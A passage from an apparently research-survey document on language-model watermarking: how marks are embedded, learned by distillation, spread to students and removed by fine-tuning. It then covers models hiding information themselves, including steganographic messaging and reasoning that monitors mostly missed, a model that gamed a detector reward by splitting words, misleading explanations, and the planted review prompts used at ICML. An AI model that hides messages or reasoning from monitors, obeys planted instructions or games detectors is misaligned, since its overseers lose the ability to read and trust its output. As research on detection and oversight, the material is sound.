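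Fine-tuning weakens all of these marks. Many users routinely tune a model to follow instructions, with no thought of watermarks. This instruction tuning left the mark fairly strong in news-like text but much weaker in answers to instructions, which make up most of what the tuned model will write. An attacker's deliberate fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all three marks, though OpenStamp's lasted best. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits made almost no difference.

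### A fixed function, visible in the weights

The developer chooses each of these edits before the model generates any text. The output-bias scheme and OpenStamp leave the computation in earlier layers unchanged for the same text, then shift the logits much as a green-list sampler would. GaussMark changes what later layers receive, but the developer draws the noise without reference to any text or task. Training never rewards the model for producing, hiding or reading the mark.

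The mark also carries no message. OpenStamp's lists depend on the context, but a key holder who works out which lists were active learns nothing that the text didn't already contain. A developer could give each recipient a differently keyed copy so that the mark identifies the copy, but that payload would be fixed at release and could not include anything the model had worked out for itself. By this measure, a direct edit is closer to a sampler-level watermark than to steganography by the model, even though it changes the policy.

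An auditor who has both the original and the released weights can subtract one from the other to see the whole edit. For the output bias, the difference is a list of numbers. For GaussMark, it is noise in one matrix, and for OpenStamp, it is a change to one layer that passes through only 254 selector values. Bakshi and colleagues keep the original output layer private to stop others from undoing the edit by subtraction. They offer detection as an online service, so outsiders can't run the test themselves, and they accept that their method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

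OpenStamp is harder to remove without the original output layer. Bakshi and colleagues wiped the marked layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, but the resulting model still had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Copying the output layer from an earlier version of the model may be easier. If the developer had already published a version with a nearly identical layer, a user could probably remove much of the mark this way.

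The developer also can't change the key after releasing the weights. If the key leaks, every downloaded copy of the model keeps it, while a company that runs its own sampler can replace a leaked key the same day.

Some researchers have started combining weight edits with training, hoping to make the mark stronger with less loss of quality. *MarkTune* (2025) starts from GaussMark and fine-tunes the model with the test statistic ψ as a reward. The weights still contain the owner's noise, and training also teaches the model to write text that scores well on a secret test.

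## Training a model to produce the mark

Training can put a watermark into a model without manual editing. The best-studied method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a watermarked teacher. Gu and colleagues tested two forms of it.

### Two ways to imitate a watermarked teacher

In the first form, the student learns to match probabilities. At every position in a training text, the watermarking rule changes the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which gives a target T(k) for each token k. The student has its own probability S(k) for the same token. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, added up over all positions:

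loss = Σ KL(T‖S), where KL(T‖S) = Σ T(k) ln(T(k) / S(k))

The divergence is zero only when the student matches the target exactly. In the weather example with green lists and δ = 2, the target is 0.53 for "overcast" and 0.12 for "grey". A student that still has the original probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50 has a divergence of about 0.33 at this position. Only the teacher's sampler has the key and the green list, so the student has to learn from many shifted probabilities which words become more likely in which contexts.

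In the second form, the teacher first writes a large amount of watermarked text, and the student then trains on it as it would on any other text. The loss depends on the probability that the student gave to the token x(t) that actually appears at each position t:

loss = Σ −ln S(x(t))

If the text continues with "overcast", the loss is 1.20 for a student that gives the word its original probability of 0.30, and 0.64 for a student that has learned to give it 0.53.

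Training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities requires access to the teacher's full output distribution and a shared vocabulary, but the training text can be unmarked. Training the student on watermarked text requires only samples from the teacher, so outsiders can do it, and the two models can have different vocabularies.

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, as both teacher and student. Each training run covered about 164 million tokens and took four to six hours on four GPUs, not counting the time to generate the watermarked text. They taught the student three schemes: green lists containing a quarter of the vocabulary, Aaronson's rule, and one that Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed in 2023. The third scheme also picks tokens by Aaronson's rule, but it takes the keyed numbers from a secret list, with one entry per position in the text, instead of hashing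 the preceding tokens. The sampler can start at different points in the list so that the same prompt leads to different answers.

The table gives the median p-value for texts of 200 tokens. Unmarked text would have a median of 0.5. For the secret list, the test compares each text with 10,000 unmarked ones, so its p-values can't fall below about 10⁻⁴.

| Watermark | Teacher, marked by its sampler | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
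|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists (δ = 2), no context | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green lists (δ = 2), 1 preceding token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green lists (δ = 2), 2 preceding tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's rule, 2 preceding tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's rule, 3 preceding tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's rule, 4 preceding tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |
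| Secret list, 1 starting point | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Secret list, 256 starting points | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 | 10⁻⁴ |

When the sampler used a single fixed green list, the student learned to produce a mark as strong as the sampler's. When the list depended on one preceding token, the student's mark was still reliably detectable. With two preceding tokens, it almost disappeared, although the teacher's mark remained just as strong. Aaronson's rule shows the same decline between two and four preceding tokens.

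Watermarking also lowered the quality of the students' text more than the teacher's. Unmarked Llama 2 text had a perplexity of 11.8. Under the secret-list scheme with one starting point, the teacher's text had a perplexity of 10.5, while the students' text had 16.5 and 15.1. A scheme that preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys can thus lose that property when a student learns it under one key. Under Aaronson's rule with two preceding tokens, about a third of all three-token sequences in the teacher's answers were repeats. The student trained on those answers also repeated itself at about that rate, while the one trained on probabilities had a rate of 11%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the second student repeated itself less because it had trained on human-written text, which contains little such repetition.

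Lowering the temperature weakens a sampler's mark because it reduces entropy. A learned mark can become stronger, because the student already gives higher probabilities to the words that the mark favours, and a low temperature amplifies this preference. For the student trained on the probabilities of one-token green lists, the median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1 to 10⁻¹² under greedy decoding, where a keyed sampler would have no choice of words.

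### How much text it takes, and who can supply it

Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training from 5 million to 164 million tokens. The mark grew stronger across this range without levelling off, and even the smallest runs left a measurable trace. For green lists based on the two preceding tokens, training five times longer lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. The student had clearly learned some of the mark, but this p-value is still far too high for a detector that must avoid false accusations.

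Mixing keys makes the watermark harder to learn. When half of the training texts were watermarked with one key and half with another, the student learned traces of both, but the median p-value for one-token green lists rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.01 for one key and 0.03 for the other. A provider could rotate keys to make copying harder, but it would then have to test every key at detection and correct for the extra chances of a false positive.

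An outsider can forge a model's watermark by training another model on its watermarked text. Gu and colleagues collected 52,000 watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. They removed the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to none of them. Those harmful answers had a median watermark p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens. A detector set to the green-list threshold of z = 4 would miss the typical answer, but a looser threshold would wrongly attribute it to Llama 2-Chat. Gu and colleagues conclude that watermarks should be used to detect machine-written text in general, not to assign blame to a particular model.

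Forgery is a smaller worry for a developer of open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can already make the model write harmful text with a genuine mark. The developer's main problem is that users change the weights.

### Which changes to the weights a mark survives

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned three of their students on ordinary web text, using at most 41 million tokens, a quarter of the amount that had taught the mark. This removed all three marks. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, extended the test to the changes that users make most often, without any wish to remove a watermark:

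- Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.
- Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero.
- Merging blends the weights of two models. The test blended the marked model with its own unmarked original, which is harsher than the usual practice of blending several descendants of the marked model.
- Fine-tuning continues training on new text, either on all the weights or on a small set of added ones (a method called LoRA).

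They applied these changes to two learned marks and to two of the direct edits from the previous section, all on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of marked 200-token texts that the detector found at a false-positive rate of 5%. Each figure is based on 100 texts, so figures near 50% have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

| Change to the model | Learned green lists | Learned secret list | Output bias | GaussMark |
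|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda method) | 100% | 79% | – | 97% |
| Merged half and half with the original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |

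Quantisation and pruning are designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and they also leave the marks in place. Fine-tuning on web text destroys all four marks. A detection rate of 9% is barely better than guessing when the false-positive rate is 5%. The output bias survives merging well, but this doesn't make it secure, since a user can delete it.

Training on mathematics weakened the marks less, partly because the test texts were news-like; the marks faded more on mathematical text. A mark therefore disappears first from the kind of writing the user trained the model for, which is also the kind the tuned model will mostly produce.

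Gloaguen and colleagues tried to place the mark in weights that later changes to the model would be less likely to disturb. They trained a model to favor the green lists, removed the mark by fine-tuning, and identified the weights that were still at least as far from their original values as they had been just after the first training. They then trained a fresh copy to produce the mark with those weights frozen. Detection improved slightly after merging but not consistently after fine-tuning.

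More training on marked text made the mark easier to detect after fine-tuning. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, they compared the standard 40 million tokens with 9 billion. One model received the 9 billion after ordinary pretraining, and another received them from the start, so it had never trained on unmarked probabilities. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% after 2,500 further steps of fine-tuning.

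| How GPT-2 learned the mark | After web text | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens, after pretraining | 47% | 48% |
| 9 billion tokens, after pretraining | 63% | 81% |
| 9 billion tokens, from the start | 57% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model trained only on watermarked probabilities kept its mark best on text outside the fine-tuning subject. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect this is because it had never learned to write without the mark. This training required about 225 times as much distillation, and the detector still missed 37% to 43% of marked texts after fine-tuning on web text. No one knows whether models thousands of times larger would also benefit.

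### Letting the mark adapt to the model

In distillation, someone else has fixed the rule and the student has to copy it. A different approach trains the model and its detector together, so that they settle on a mark between them. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a 2024 method of this kind by Xiaojun Xu and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the detector D scores an unmarked reference answer y and the model's own answer y′. Training adjusts both networks to minimise:

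D(x, y) − D(x, y′) + λR

The detector reduces this quantity by giving the reference a low score and the model's answer a high one. The model reduces it by writing answers that the detector scores higher. The penalty R, weighted by λ, grows as the model drifts from its original version. Without the penalty, the model could get a perfect score by ending every answer with the same odd word.

This method uses rewards differently from MarkTune, where the owner's noise fixes the test in advance. Here the detector's weights are the only key, and nobody chooses the pattern. The detector's score has no p-value, so the owner has to set a threshold using sample texts. Gloaguen and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can offer statistical guarantees. They left it out of their durability tests because they could not train it to an acceptable text quality, so its resistance to fine-tuning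 still lacks an independent check.

This method is the closest in this section to covert signalling. Training rewards the model for adding a signal to its text that a partner network can detect, while keeping the text normal in appearance. The signal carries no message beyond its own presence. Whether such training would make a model better at hiding messages is a separate question.

OpenMark, the main method in *OpenMarkX*, also lets the mark adapt but keeps the structure of distillation. It started from a measurement on Llama 3 8B, in which a student that had imitated green lists produced noticeably fewer green tokens than its teacher, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.84. The detector tested for the original rule, which the student had learned only approximately.

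OpenMark replaces the hash with a small neural network, which the paper calls a watermark policy. (In this sense, the word means the rule for the mark, not the language model.) The procedure is as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns the last ten words into a list of numbers that represents their content.
2. The watermark network converts this list into a shift between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
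3. The teacher adds the shifts, multiplied by δ, to its logits.
4. The student trains to match the resulting probabilities, and the watermark network trains at the same time to produce shifts that the student can match.

Shifts of zero are the easiest to match, but they would leave no mark, so an extra term in the loss keeps the shifts away from zero. The term also balances the shifts across the vocabulary and across contexts, so that no word is permanently favored. To detect the mark, the owner uses the same network and averages the shifts of the tokens in a text.

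OpenMark also prepares the student for fine-tuning. Its developers first compared three kinds of further training. Watermarked text preserved the mark, raw text eroded it, and text written with the shifts reversed erased it fastest. Reversed text thus gives an estimate of the direction in which the weights would move to lose the mark. The full loss for the student's weights θ is:

L(θ) + β[A(θ) − A(θ − αd)]

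L is the distillation loss, A is the same kind of loss measured against the reversed watermark, and d is the direction that raises A fastest. A step of length α in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − αd, lowers A. The bracketed term measures how much closer this step would bring the model to the reversed watermark. Training keeps this term small so that an actual step of this kind changes the mark less.

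On Llama 3 8B, OpenMark detected 92% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for ordinary distilled green lists. It raised perplexity from 3.6 to 4.2, while the green lists raised it to 4.9. With a fixed network in place of the co-trained one, detection fell to 86%, so joint training accounts for part of the gain. OpenMark still detected 28% of marked texts after the model was merged in equal parts with the original, and 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. The best rivals detected 14% and 8%, respectively. OpenMark withstands these changes better than the other methods, but it misses five in six marked texts after routine fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't rely on it.

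The method's own developers reported these figures. They are also hard to compare with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, who used an older model and different settings and found that far more of the learned green-list mark remained after fine-tuning on the same mathematical data.

### Why the best-hidden marks are the hardest to learn

The distillation results suggest that when a rule depends on more preceding tokens, the mark is better hidden and a student learns less of it. Part of this follows from the definition of undetectability. If a student could learn an undetectable mark from samples and reproduce it in contexts that were missing from its training, an observer without the key could use the student to expose the mark.

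The observer collects many texts from a system that may or may not be watermarked, and trains a student on them. Then the observer requests new texts, and for each token in a new context divides the student's probability by the original model's. If the system has no watermark, this ratio averages exactly 1, whatever the student has learned, because:

Σ p(k) · S(k)/p(k) = Σ S(k) = 1

If the system is watermarked and the student has learned which words gain, the average is higher. The one-layer tournament from the weather example raises "grey" from 0.50 to 0.725. Take a student that has learned half of every shift:

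| Next word | Original model | Watermarked system | Student | Student ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.6125 | 1.225 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.2175 | 0.725 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.1088 | 0.725 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.0725 | 0.0613 | 1.225 |

The ratio averages 1 for words drawn from the original model and about 1.12 for words drawn from the watermarked system. The excess of 0.12 equals the increase in the student's share of words with bit 1, from 0.55 to 0.67. A few thousand tokens would be enough to tell the two systems apart.

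An undetectable watermark rules out every such test that runs in reasonable time, so no training method that runs in reasonable time can produce a student with a noticeable gain in new contexts. The student would have to predict the output of a pseudorandom function on a new input, and the function's security means that nobody can do this without the key.

Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, connect detectability and learnability in another way. A probabilistic automaton is a machine that moves at random between a finite number of states and produces a symbol at each move. They show that the secret-list scheme corresponds to a very simple automaton, a ring with one state per entry in the list. Efficient methods exist for learning such automata, which Wang and Shang offer as one explanation of why an observer can detect many current watermarks.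 To build an undetectable scheme, they use a richer class of automata in which the symbols do not reveal the state. Its security depends on the conjecture that no efficient method can recover a secret from many simple equations when some of the answers are wrong.

Their account fits the distillation results for the secret list. Averaged over keys, a short answer from that scheme has exactly the same distribution as one from the unmarked model, yet both student models learned the mark well when the list had one starting point. A list of 256 entries is short enough to memorise. Preserving the probabilities of a single answer is therefore not enough to keep a model from learning the mark, which also needs enough different patterns.

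The green-list results can be checked by counting contexts. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Preceding tokens | Possible contexts | Training tokens per possible context | Median p-value of the student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 164 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 32,000 | about 5,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | about 1 billion | 0.16 | 0.1 |

When the list depends on one preceding token, the student can learn the list for each common token separately, and most contexts it later encounters will have appeared in training. If the list depends on two preceding tokens, most possible pairs never appear in training. Some pairs, such as "of the", appear very often, which would explain why a weak signal remained and why longer training strengthened it.

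This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gu and colleagues did not use a strong hash. For two or more tokens, their implementation adds up the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary and hashes the sum. Two tokens can produce only about 64,000 different sums, so a student that learned to add the numbers would need to memorise only twice as many lists as for a single token. The results suggest that the students did not learn this shortcut, but no security proof ruled it out. Context width also doesn't fully explain which watermarks the students learned. With two preceding tokens, they learned Aaronson's rule but hardly learned the green lists, probably because Aaronson's rule leaves far more signal in each token.

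A student model can learn OpenMark's rule even though it depends on ten preceding words. The rule computes its shifts with a smooth function of the words' content, so what the student learns in one context carries over to similar ones. Distilled green lists fail with a context of only two tokens, and *OpenMarkX* reports an AUC of just 0.54 for them on Llama 3 8B, where 0.5 is guessing. Their pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, so the student cannot apply what it learns in one context to another. However, a smooth function is harder to keep secret, since an outsider with enough marked and unmarked samples could learn it too.

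The argument applies only to students that learn from marked outputs alone. In principle, a large enough network that received the key could compute the function instead of guessing it. But the key would then be in the weights that everyone downloads, and none of the methods above trains a network to do this computation. The argument also doesn't apply to contexts that recur, where memorization is enough, or to codes that a model develops for itself, which only the model and its reader have to be able to learn.

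### Marks that spread by accident

Developers often train new models on text from existing ones. If that text carries a watermark, the new model may pick up a trace of it, even if nobody wants it to. Sander and colleagues showed this in 2024 and call such watermarks radioactive. A provider can use the effect to find out whether a competitor has trained on its model's answers without permission.

*TextSeal* describes such a test on reasoning text. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems under three watermarks: Aaronson's rule, TextSeal and SynthID-Text, each with a context of three tokens. The researchers then trained a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the correct, well-formed solutions to problems it could not already solve, about 2,000 to 2,400 per watermark.

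To look for traces, they fed the training texts back into the student and recorded the token that it considered most likely at each position. If training had passed on the mark, these predictions should have higher keyed numbers than chance would give. Two precautions keep the test honest:

- Within a text, the test scores each three-token context only at its first appearance. Later on, the student could simply copy the marked word from earlier in the text.
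- Across all texts, the test counts each combination of context and predicted token only once, because repeats would bring the same keyed number again.

This left between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per watermark. All three marks had passed to the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to high-entropy positions. When the researchers trained on the same number of solutions for each scheme, Aaronson's rule left the strongest trace. The marks did not noticeably hamper learning. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the student's score rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80% with each watermark, and to 75.5% with unmarked solutions.

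These tiny p-values are compatible with the distillation results, in which a three-token context left almost no mark, because the two tests measure different things. Gu and colleagues tested whether the student's own new text would set off the detector. TextSeal's test uses the contexts on which the student trained and combines faint evidence from more than a million of them. A student that had memorised part of its training text would pass this test without being able to mark anything new, which is consistent with the learnability argument. The test therefore supports a claim about what the student trained on, but not a claim that its later writing is traceable. To run the test, the provider must have kept the marked texts and be able to query the student with them.

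Apparently harmless training text can transmit a model's traits as well as watermarks. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences. The student then named owls much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

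In both cases, a student acquires something that a reader would not find in the text. But the subliminal effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem that if two models share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs pulls the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Watermarks don't need this shared origin. Gu and colleagues passed a green-list watermark from Llama 2 to Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model from a different family with a different vocabulary. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the median p-value for detecting the watermark in Pythia's output was 4 × 10⁻⁶. The pattern is in the words, so any model that learns from them can pick it up. Someone with the key can also measure the watermark in the training text before a student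 is trained on it, which isn't possible for a subliminal trait because it has no key.

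## Information hiding carried out by the model itself

A watermarking sampler waits for the model's probabilities and then applies a key to them. A policy that hides a message has no such later step. It has to work the message into the probabilities while it computes them, and it needs four things:

- a message, either in its context or in its internal activations
- a scheme for turning the message into words, which the reader also knows or can guess
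- probabilities that change with the message
- a cover text that still reads like an ordinary answer

Even then, the policy only sets the probability of each word, and the sampler draws at random. In the earlier example of four equally likely words, a policy sent one bit by putting a probability of 0.89 on one pair of words or the other. Each bit therefore arrives correctly 89% of the time, and an eight-bit message arrives without error only 39% of the time. The policy can repeat bits or make the right words almost certain, but both use up entropy that a watermark could have used. At temperature 0 these random errors disappear, because the sampler always takes the most likely token. Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting tests at that setting, which favours the model.

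### Marks made on instruction

An in-context watermark is the easiest kind of information hiding for a model because the prompt supplies both the message and the scheme for hiding it. It suits people who want to watermark text but can't control the sampler, such as conference organisers who don't know which chatbot a reviewer might use.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested four instructions on two OpenAI models. They gave each instruction either directly or hidden in a full research paper that the model had to review. The table shows how many marked 300-word texts the detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

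| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, hidden in a paper | o3-mini, direct | o3-mini, hidden in a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an invisible character after every word | 100% | 71.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Favour words with certain first letters | 0.6% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Favour words from a list | 32.0% | 5.4% | 93.0% | 97.4% |
| Start sentences with the letters of a secret string | 3.6% | 0.2% | 100% | 98.2% |

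GPT-4o-mini could add invisible characters, which doesn't require choosing words, but paraphrasing or printing the text removes them. It mostly failed at the other three tasks, while o3-mini did well at all four. A judging model rated the quality of o3-mini's unmarked answers 4.99 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for those with chosen sentence beginnings and 4.28 for those with favoured first letters.

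By August 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues had tested newer models. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), they gave 14 models the same 500 questions and three kinds of instruction. The table shows detection rates for some of the models, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Favour tokens from a list | Favour certain first letters | Spell a string with sentence beginnings |
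|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B after training | 92.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The token list is the closest test of whether a model can do the job of a green-list sampler, which only has to add δ to the logits of the listed tokens. When the models were given the list in the prompt, the detector found the best model's mark 12% of the time. The 2025 word list worked much better for o3-mini, but it contained whole adjectives, adverbs and verbs, and o3-mini was not among the 14 models tested with the token list.

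Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction about first letters too closely, which raised the perplexity of its answers to 67.6. Claude Opus 4.5 left a mark that was almost as easy to detect, but its answers had a perplexity of only 7.0.

The last two rows show the effect of adding training. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a copy of each model as a teacher and shifted its logits towards the mark. The student received the instruction instead and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. A further round of training rewarded answers that scored well with the detector. Rewards alone were a poor substitute. On sentence beginnings, reward training brought Qwen3-14B to 99.4%, but the model did this by splitting words and adding odd formatting so that the detector misidentified the right letters as the start of a sentence.

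A student that imitates a watermarked teacher, as in the previous section, learns the pattern of one key. These students received a different key in the prompt with every example, so they had to learn the more general skill of turning an instruction into a mark. However, anyone who can read the prompt has the key and can check for the mark.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used instructed marks on a large scale in 2026, as its organisers describe in a post from March of that year, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. To check on them, the organisers added text to every submission's PDF that a model would read but a person would not see. In this text, they instructed the model to include two particular phrases in its review.

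The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, who had tried several versions of it with three models on 100 submissions to another conference. It is easier for the model than the statistical marks above, because the phrases are visible in the review and the reviewer just doesn't know that they mean anything.

The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each paper had broken the rule.

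Penalties like these require a very low rate of false accusations, and the random choice of phrases provides one. The organisers drew each paper's pair from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, which allows about 14 billion pairs. Suppose a reviewer writing without a language model uses ten phrases from the dictionary. Those ten make 45 pairs, so the chance that one of them matches the paper's pair is about 3 in a billion. At that rate, the expected number of false matches across some 80,000 reviews would be about 0.00025.

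This calculation fails if the reviewer has seen the hidden text, since they might have quoted it themselves. The organisers therefore had a person read every flagged review. A match also doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used a language model at some point.

The number of undetected cases is unknown. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. However, the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew of it could delete the instruction or rewrite the model's answer. The organisers expected to catch mainly people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into the form.

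Researchers disagree about whether conferences should use hidden prompts to catch AI-generated peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls them "viable and feasible" and reports overwhelming support from researchers.

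The method also depends on models following instructions planted in the documents they read. Attackers exploit this weakness to take control of models, and Liu and colleagues describe their peer-review test as the same technique with the roles reversed. A provider that teaches its models to ignore planted instructions would protect its customers but also disable the mark.

### What counts as hiding

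In these cases, people outside the model choose the mark and can test for it. Supervisors worry more about a model that hides information from them, but researchers have applied the word "steganography" to several behaviours that need different remedies. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, reserves it for writing that conceals the very fact that it conceals something. With the narrower terms of Schulz and colleagues, this gives the following distinctions:

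| Behaviour | What a monitor reads | What the text carries |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | Ordinary text on another subject | Information that the model already had |
| Steganographic reasoning | Ordinary text on another subject | Steps that the model reads back and builds on |
| Ciphered text | Text in code, or familiar words with changed meanings | Real content, for anyone who works out the code |
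| Illegible reasoning | Fragments that make no attempt to look normal | Possibly real steps |
| Misleading explanation | A clear and plausible justification | No hidden content, because the true reason is missing |

A monitor can flag ciphered or illegible text without understanding it. A misleading explanation is harder to catch, and a decoder would not help because the text contains no hidden message. Paraphrasing distinguishes such an explanation from steganographic reasoning, because it leaves a false justification intact but may destroy hidden steps that depend on the exact words. Karpov cites a 2025 experiment in which Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to reason in paraphrased text and detected no encoded reasoning, which is weak evidence that the model had not been relying on any.

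So far, training pressure has mostly produced the behaviours in the lower half of the table. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that penalties on visible reasoning led models to encode it, which is ciphered text under Karpov's classification. Karpov also cites 2025 work by Anthropic in which prompting and training against a monitor mainly led to misleading explanations.

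### Hiding a message from the prompt

Tests of hidden messaging usually give the model a message, a scheme for hiding it and an unrelated question to answer. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that frontier models could pass hidden messages when prompted to. Karpov measured how this ability changes with message length and model age.

Karpov's test covers 34 models from six families and more than 10,000 trials. Each model answers an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of numbers using a rule given in the prompt. The table shows the average share of numbers that two of the best models hid correctly, followed by the share of trials in which they got every digit right.

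| Digits to hide | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok Code Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92%, 54% | 76%, 37% |
| 8 | 79%, 54% | 65%, 23% |
| 16 | 29%, 0% | 36%, 4% |
| 26 | 19%, 0% | 20%, 1% |

By chance, a digit would be correct about 6% of the time. Much of the decline comes from numbers with two or three digits. When the sequence was eight single digits, Opus 4.5 hid all of them correctly in every trial.

The sequences were regular, such as the numbers from 1 to 8, and only a handful of regular sequences fit into eight single digits. The test therefore shows that the model can follow a rule for eight sentences while writing a sensible answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model can send eight arbitrary digits.

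A monitoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the question and the answer without access to the scheme. In the results Karpov reports for three of the strongest models, the monitor missed at least 88% of the answers in every group, and about 99% of those in which Opus 4.5 hid single digits. Schulz and colleagues later found the same with other schemes and newer models in tests from July 2026. Several models encoded given values accurately in text that a monitor rated as inconspicuous.

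### When the reader is another model

Most studies of hidden messages count a transmission as successful if a second model returns the original message, so a failure could come from either the model that hid the message or the one that read it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two kinds of failure by also checking the text with a program.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a total of 7,200 answers under six encoding rules. In 168 of them, the program found the message although the reading model had missed it. In 706 answers, the message was in a pattern that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, Claude 23 and GPT 8.

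The rules specified how to convert the message into symbols but often did not specify how the symbols should appear in the text, so Gemini used patterns of its own. Other models could hardly read them. For one of these patterns, the researchers gave the same 158 texts, almost all written by Gemini, to all three models. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT recovered 19, and Claude recovered 1.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the earlier suggestion that copies of one model could agree on a code more easily than different models could, although all three models had received the conversion rule. The gap was partly due to not knowing the pattern. On another set of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to find the symbols. GPT improved only from 16 to 30.

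The researchers discovered some of the patterns by looking through the answers, so they treat those results as exploratory. To check for coincidences, they searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none. However, a pattern that yields the message doesn't prove that the model intended it.

Tailor and colleagues also took texts that Gemini had read correctly and edited them to change the hidden message. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed a single character, it returned the new message in only 4 of 58 cases and the original in 44. Gemini probably reads the text but corrects what looks like a spelling mistake. If so, ordinary language works as a simple error-correcting code for two models and would partly compensate for the wrong bits that random sampling introduces.

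### Hiding the reasoning itself

To solve a problem in secret, a model has to do more than pass on a known message. It has to work out a step, hide the result in its text, read it back and continue from there. Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small success, in which models tracked a variable with two possible values through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate it and concluded that the gain probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

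Karpov looked for an advantage that nothing else could explain. The test used arithmetic, equations and mazes, set at a difficulty where each model could solve the problem with written steps but usually not without them. A trial counted as a success only under four conditions:

- The model gave the right answer to the hidden problem.
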